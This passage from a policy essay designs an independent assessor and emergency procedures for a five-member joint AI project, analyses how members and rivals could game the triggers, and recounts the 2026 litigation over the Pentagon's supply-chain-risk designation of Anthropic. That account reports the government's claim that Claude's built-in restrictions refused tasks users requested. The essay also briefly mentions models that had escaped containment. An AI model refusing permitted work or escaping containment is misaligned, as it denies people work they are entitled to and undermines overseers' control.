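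The EU's rules limit access too. A request for a company's confidential information needs the support of a third of the panel (20 of 60 experts). Officials then decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and they can refuse it on security grounds. If they approve it, the material goes only to the task's lead expert and other contributors. A joint project could also limit access to a small group, but it shouldn't let A decide whether a request for A's own file is proportionate.

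After reading the file, the assessors could tell B and C, without naming anyone, what kinds of source it relies on, how many are independent of each other and whether any has been wrong before. If A still refuses access, the assessors should leave the report out of their finding. A can still protect its source, but it can't use that source to set aside B's veto. Khan warns that sharing classified material may be harder than collecting it, so the members should arrange security clearances and a secure reading room before anyone needs them.

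### How sure the assessor must be

The EU panel can send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a systemic risk, according to *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, springlex's copy of that part of the AI Act. This low standard makes sense because little follows automatically from an alert. The Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of member states (*Article 90, EU AI Act*). An alert that could end B's veto needs stronger evidence.

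The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. With K again as the harm of a false alarm, L as that of a missed emergency and p as the chance that the emergency is real, acting does less expected harm than waiting if

p > K / (K + L).

A charter can set a different level for each kind of step. Every level implies a view about costs, which the members can debate before they sign.

| What the finding would allow | Minimum probability | What that level implies |
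|---|---|---|
| An inquiry | 5% | Missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless inquiry |
| Steps the project can reverse | 20% | Missing an emergency is 4 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Steps it can't reverse | 80% | A false alarm is 4 times as bad as missing an emergency |

A will object to the last row, since a rival's decisive lead might be just as permanent as a release of weights. If the members think the two mistakes are equally bad, the level should be 50%. "More likely than not" is the right test only in that case, even though it sounds neutral.

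The assessor estimates the probability of only the certified fact, such as the size of the run. These levels are therefore minimums, and the members must still judge how dangerous the run is.

### Disagreement, deadlines and no answer

The EU panel needs a simple majority of its members to send an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The joint project's seven assessors could instead each write down a probability and report the median. Suppose they write 30%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 95%. The median is 70%, and it stays there even if the most sceptical assessor changes 30% to zero. A member of the project would have to influence four of the seven assessors to move the median to any value it liked. The report should also give the full range and let any assessor explain a dissent, because C may find the reasons for the 30% estimate more persuasive than the 70% median.

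Taking the median avoids a tied vote, but sometimes the evidence doesn't support any number. If four assessors think so, the body should certify that it can't decide, as it would for a model it could not test. The vetoes would then stay in place unless the members vote for temporary, reversible steps.

Deadlines need a similar default. In OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release a model if the government's evaluator hasn't finished in time. Khan objects that the evaluation would then be weakest when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. In the joint project, A would benefit from handing over its file late if the vetoes were suspended at the deadline. If a first finding were due within 72 hours and a full one within 14 days, the 14 days would be about 8% of a six-month training run. A single seven-day extension would raise that to 12%.

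The members vote after they receive the finding. If invoking emergency authority takes four votes out of five, A, D and E need B or C to join them. B has already refused, so the outcome depends on C, which has asked for evidence. A good assessor would help most by giving C a reason to believe or reject A's report.

### What the members and the public may read

The EU panel publishes its members' names and interests, its rules of procedure and its opinions, but withholds trade secrets and information bearing on the Union's strategic interests. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact the public version of an assessment but require it to describe and justify each redaction. Officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the review could include reading the unredacted text.

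In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. The joint project could publish its methods and thresholds when the members sign, since these reveal little about any source. It could later publish a summary of each finding. Cleared officials from all five members would get a fuller version, and the assessor would seal the complete file for a later inquiry.

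### Capture, leaks, delay and mandate

A could capture the assessor, which might come to see the world as A does because A has most of the evidence and employs many of the experts. Capture might happen through the choice of tests. Khan observes that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", where RSI means AI that speeds up its own development. Appointment by elimination and a separate fund reduce the risk, and so would analysts from B and C who can question the methods. The IAEA rejected the Niger documents even though the United States, its largest funder, had supplied them, which is some evidence that independence is possible. But the finding didn't stop the invasion of Iraq, which began within two weeks.

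The FRONTIER Act would also shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. ARI accepts some protection while the government examines the same models, but not once the public depends on the verifiers' work. Lawsuits would be a poor check on a joint body anyway, because B can't recover a lost veto in court. A track record would be a better check, but breakouts are too rare to provide one. An outside auditor could instead score the assessors on smaller forecasts, such as whether a certain site will draw 100 MW by March.

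Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. If every reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 3% with three readers, 7% with seven and 45% with sixty. This is a good reason to let only three assessors read A's file. It doesn't justify having no assessors, because A would then have to show the file to C or ask C to trust it blindly.

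New bodies start slowly. The EU's experts took up their posts in June 2026, and their panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then it had contributed questions for the Commission to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, but it was still working out the scope of its first projects. The IAEA's inquiry into Iran's undeclared sites took more than six years from the first samples at Turquzabad to the vote. A joint project can't wait that long, so the assessor has to start work when the project does. If it is already tracking chip sales and construction when A's report arrives, it only has to add the report to what it already knows. Two practice cases a year would show whether it can meet the 72-hour limit.

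**Mandate.** B's parliament may ask why seven unelected experts should help to take away its veto. Part of the answer is that the experts only establish facts, and governments vote on what to do. ARI's blueprint likewise leaves every binding consequence to the government. But if members need a finding to act without unanimity, the assessors can block action by declining to make one. They can't block a unanimous decision, because then there is no veto to set aside, but they can stop four members who are convinced when the assessors are not. A would have to accept that power to get B to join.

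### A sample charter

1. **Task.** The Assessor certifies facts about the project and its rivals. It doesn't decide whether an emergency exists or what the project should do.
2. **Appointment.** Seven assessors each serve one term of six years. Each member may strike two names from a public list of 20, and the members choose from the rest by four votes of five. No assessor may work for an AI developer or hold a financial interest in one.
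3. **Removal.** Four members may remove an assessor for a conflict of interest, a breach of secrecy or a serious failure to follow the published methods. An outside panel must first give its advice. Nobody may remove an assessor while a finding is pending.
4. **Money and staff.** The members pay into a fund that the Assessor controls and that holds a year's budget in reserve. Staff take no instructions from any member.
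5. **Access.** Members open all project sites, records and systems to the Assessor. Three assessors, at least two of them from outside the member concerned, may read any intelligence that the member relies on. If the member refuses, the Assessor disregards that intelligence.
6. **Timing.** Any member or any two assessors may request a finding. The Assessor gives a first finding within 72 hours and a full one within 14 days. It may extend the second deadline once, by seven days.
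7. **Finding.** Each assessor states a probability. The Assessor reports the median, the range, the kinds of evidence used, any dissent and what it has not established.
8. **No finding.** If four assessors consider the evidence too thin, the Assessor certifies that it can't decide and lists what is missing. The vetoes continue, but four members may approve reversible steps for up to 14 days. They may not renew those steps without new evidence.
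9. **Decision.** If the median is at least 20%, four members may suspend the vetoes for reversible steps. For other steps the median must be at least 80% in a full finding. An abstention counts as a vote against.
10. **Publication.** The Assessor publishes its methods at once and a summary of each finding within 30 days, and explains anything it leaves out. It keeps the complete file under seal for at least five years.
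11. **Review.** An outside auditor reports every year on the Assessor's independence, staffing, speed and forecasts.

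## How each approach is gamed and what limits it

Anyone who reads an emergency clause can plan around it. A rival would like the joint project to stay slow, and the members already disagree about when to act. In the five-member example, A wants the vetoes suspended, B wants to keep its own, and C is undecided. Each of them can manipulate the procedure without openly breaking it, and so can whoever has the power to declare an emergency. Drafters can make this harder, but nearly every remedy also slows or silences people acting honestly.

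### A rival that knows where the line is

A rival can stay just below a threshold with little delay. Suppose the trigger is 10^27 FLOP and the rival stops at 9 × 10^26. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods make up for the missing tenth in about three weeks, and the vetoes stay in place because the rival never reached the trigger.

A rival can also shift its effort to work that the clause doesn't cover. A trigger based on single training runs misses a developer that splits the work across several runs or uses its compute to run existing models as researchers. Drafters could instead count all the compute a developer uses in a year to improve its AI. That would cover both cases in principle, but it would also cover more harmless work, and outsiders can seldom tell what a rival's chips are doing.

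Using several different kinds of indicators, such as chip purchases, electricity use, hiring and test results, helps more because hiding all of them is much harder than hiding one. Suppose each of these four has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quiet quarter and a 60% chance of revealing a real breakout, and that their errors are independent. If any one indicator is enough to set off the trigger, the project gets a false alarm in 19% of quiet quarters and notices 97% of breakouts. Requiring two to agree cuts false alarms to 1.4% of quiet quarters, but the project then notices only 82% of breakouts, or 65% if a rival completely hides one indicator. If all four had to agree, a rival could defeat the trigger every time by hiding one.

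Keeping the test questions secret would stop a rival from training its model to fail them, and the members could still publish the subjects and the passing score. But B would have to trust that the hidden questions are fair. The assessor would also have to replace questions that leak or stop being useful, and the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Running both sets on the project's own model would at least show how much they differ in difficulty.

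### A member that wants the vetoes suspended

A can keep running tests until one gives an alarming result. If it runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The members can prevent this by listing the tests beforehand and requiring A to report every result. But a new danger may show up only in a test that nobody listed, so A should be able to submit an extra test if the assessor can repeat it.

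A can also leak its evidence. A newspaper story about a rival's secret model would pressure C's government, which might be unable to answer without revealing what it knows. The assessor could ignore all leaked material, but leaks are sometimes true, and a whistleblower may have no safer way to report. A narrower rule would let a leak start an inquiry but not count towards the assessor's finding until the assessor had seen the original material.

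Over a longer period, A can press for a lower threshold. A delay of 90 days before any change applies would stop A from moving the threshold to fit an existing alarm. At the sixfold rate, though, the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than a third in 90 days, so each new threshold would be out of date on the day it took effect. When they sign, the members could agree to halve the threshold every five months and apply the delay only to departures from that schedule. If progress slowed, this would put B at a disadvantage, because the threshold would keep falling until ordinary models crossed it.

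### Making a false alarm costly

A penalty for unfounded alarms would discourage all of these moves. Suppose a member gains G from suspending the vetoes, whether or not the emergency is real. A later review catches an unfounded alarm with probability q and imposes a penalty F. If the member believes that the breakout is real with probability p, it expects to gain

G − (1 − p)qF.

This is positive only if

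p > 1 − G / (qF).

With G = 1, q = 0.5 and F = 5, the cut-off is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. A penalty of 2 or less would deter nobody, because even a member that knew its alarm was false could expect at least to break even by raising it.

Doubling the penalty to 10 raises the cut-off to 80%. That blocks more pretexts, but it also keeps A silent when it honestly sees a 70% chance of a breakout. The members would certainly want to hear about that danger, since the sample charter lets them take reversible steps at a probability of only 20%. A penalty of 2.5 would lower A's cut-off to 20%, and a penalty of 10 would match the 80% that the charter requires for irreversible steps. The members could therefore set the penalty according to what A asks to do, although A would probably also gain more from irreversible steps.

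Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn a well-founded alarm with probability r, the cut-off becomes

p > (qF − G) / [(q − r)F].

| Penalty F | Cut-off if reviewers never condemn a sound alarm | Cut-off if they do so 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | A never raises the alarm |
| 20 | 90% | A never raises the alarm |

With even a modest error rate, then, a penalty of 10 stops A from warning its partners even when it is certain.

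In the model, A cares only about the vetoes and the penalty. If acting in a real emergency also saves A an amount V, its cut-off (with accurate reviewers) becomes (qF − G) / (V + qF). With V = 5 and F = 5, that is 20% instead of 60%. A member that the rival could badly hurt will still speak up, but one with less to lose, perhaps D, may keep quiet.

Deterrence depends on q multiplied by F, so a penalty of 2.5 with a review that catches every unfounded alarm deters as well as a penalty of 5 with a review that catches half of them. Spending on better reviews is probably more useful than raising the penalty, since better reviewers also condemn fewer sound warnings. Reviewers should punish A for misstating its evidence, but not for honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A could still mislead its partners by carefully selecting which true facts to present. A would also have to deposit the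 penalty when it joined, because it supplies the chips and B could hardly collect from it afterwards.

### A member that wants to keep its veto

B can delay a finding without voting against it. It may hold records that the assessor needs, such as a chip-equipment maker's sales, and be slow to hand them over. It can also dispute, in turn, the estimates of how many chips the rival has, how fast they run, and how much of their time goes to training. All of these estimates are uncertain, so B can always raise a reasonable objection.

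If B refuses to release records, the assessor could assume that the records support the alarm. The charter treats A similarly, since the assessor disregards any intelligence that A won't show. But B may be protecting a company's trade secrets, and A could deliberately ask for records that B can't release. The assessor would need to judge whether the refusal was reasonable before drawing any conclusion from it.

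The members could also settle some technical questions in advance, such as how much training a site with a given power supply could do in six months. B couldn't reopen those questions during a breakout, but the project would be stuck with any mistake in the agreed method until the members changed it.

A deadline for objections would prevent endless argument but could make findings less accurate. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about a month to discover that the Niger documents were false, and the sample charter allows at most 21 days for a full finding, so a strict deadline could have cut that check short. The members could let late proof of forgery reopen a finding at any time, which would protect B as long as the project had not yet done anything irreversible.

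A can't suspend the vetoes without C's vote, so C may ask for extra chips or a trade concession in return. The members could require each other to disclose such deals, though a concession made in an unrelated negotiation would be hard to trace. A secret ballot wouldn't help, because the motion can pass over B's opposition only if everyone else votes for it, so A would know from its passing that C had voted yes.

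### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Declarations can be abused more simply, because the person with the power can use it to win an argument. People still dispute whether the Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

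The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for this order. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after the announcement.

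The government says it could not depend on Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way abroad. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might cut off access at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

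Anthropic answers that it can't see, change or stop a model once it is running on the Department's systems, and that the Department tests each version before use. The government gave the courts no evidence to the contrary in the California case. One of the incidents the government cites took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic also told the Department before the designation that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation. It regards the designation as punishment for its public views on AI safety.

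Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| Question | California trial court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must they threaten to do? | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
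| Can open insistence on contract terms count? | No, the law concerns covert acts | Yes, if the terms restrict how the product works |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, and nothing showed that the matter was urgent | Yes, the Department told it promptly and let it respond |
| Why did the Department act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

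Much of the difference depends on how a few words are read. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, and that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Department found unreasonable.

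The judges also differed over how much to defer to the Secretary. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeal judges questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess him at all. Both later voted to uphold the designation. The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the government deserved deference but found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

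The government's behaviour is the best evidence for Anthropic's account. Officials threatened to label the same product both essential and dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Under Secretary who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here". Agencies later sought access to Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model. But a buyer can want a product and still refuse to rely on it under the seller's conditions, and the military has good reason to avoid a tool that might decline a task. That reason would justify choosing another supplier, but it is much weaker support for barring contractors from all dealings with the company.

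On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

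The dispute was about a supplier, not a partner in a joint project, and nobody claimed that a rival was breaking out. But A might make Hegseth's complaint about B. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and the memorandum treated the company's contract terms as an "operational veto" that met the legal definition of a risk. If an emergency clause could be read as broadly, A could present B's veto as the emergency. Drafters can prevent this by stating that a member's lawful use of its veto is never evidence of an emergency, but they would then need a separate procedure for a member that really was helping the rival.

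### Limits on whoever declares

**Separating the declarer from the power.** In the Roman republic, a consul named a dictator to handle an emergency and normally chose someone else, so the official who declared the need did not get the authority. A joint project could likewise bar A's officials from declaring an emergency that A would manage. An outsider will know less than A and take longer to decide, and may also act too slowly because they have nothing to gain from acting. A may also find ways to reward a helpful declarer later.

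**Milder measures.** Both American laws allow a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Department had considered. A joint project could require the declarer, before the vetoes lapse, to list each milder step and explain why it would fail. This might take a few hours, and a careless declarer could fill the list with stock phrases, but B would have something specific to challenge.

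**A refusal to decide.** Ryoji Morii, an expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, warns that a shutdown power invites abuse if too few people hold it and is useless when needed if too many do. The members could name one person to make the declaration, and decide themselves if that person hasn't answered within 72 hours. A timid declarer might then let the deadline pass to avoid blame.

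**Expiry and renewal.** An expiry date ends an emergency that no one remembers to renew, but it doesn't stop a declarer who is determined to keep renewing. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades. A known end date also gives A a reason to take its most drastic steps early, so an expiry clause protects B only if it bars those steps during the first period.

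In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. A President could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Almost everybody will vote for emergency powers shortly after an attack, but as the fear fades, a smaller and smaller minority can end them.

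In Forethought's design, the US has 52% of the vote and could win the first vote alone. At a 60% threshold, it would need eight more points from its partners. At 70%, it would still be three points short with the support of all eight other founders, and at 80%, adding every country in good standing would bring it only to 77%. Rising thresholds work less well with five equal votes, because 70% and 80% both require four members. The sample charter already requires four, so the threshold could only rise to unanimity, which would give B its veto back. A small project could instead raise the probability that the assessor must find, for example from 20% to 35% and then to 50%.

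Requiring ever larger majorities to renew emergency powers is dangerous if the emergency lasts. Once renewal requires 80%, just over a fifth of the votes can end the powers while the rival is still advancing, and members who know this can demand something in return for their support.

**New facts for a repeat.** A declarer could escape the rising majorities by letting an emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. The FRONTIER Act guards against this in its provisional orders by requiring materially different facts for a repeat. A joint project would need a stricter test, since a rival that is still training produces new facts every day. That test could require the assessor's median probability to have risen by at least ten points since the first declaration. But a rival may hide its work after the first alarm, which would leave the danger as great as before with no new facts to report.

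**Review afterwards** should be done by people who took no part in the declaration. Anthropic asked the Department itself to reconsider, and the Department formally refused on 3 June, three months after the designation, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Anthropic had also gone to court on 9 March, but the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court weighed the military's needs during a conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under that law therefore stayed in force for more than six months before the court ruled on whether it was legal.

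B could not count on a court to treat its loss as contained, and A might have released the weights by the time any review finished. A later inquiry would protect B mainly by deterring A, depending on what A expected it to find. It might also make honest declarers hesitate over a real breakout, much as WHO officials hesitated over Ebola after the criticism of their swine flu alarm.
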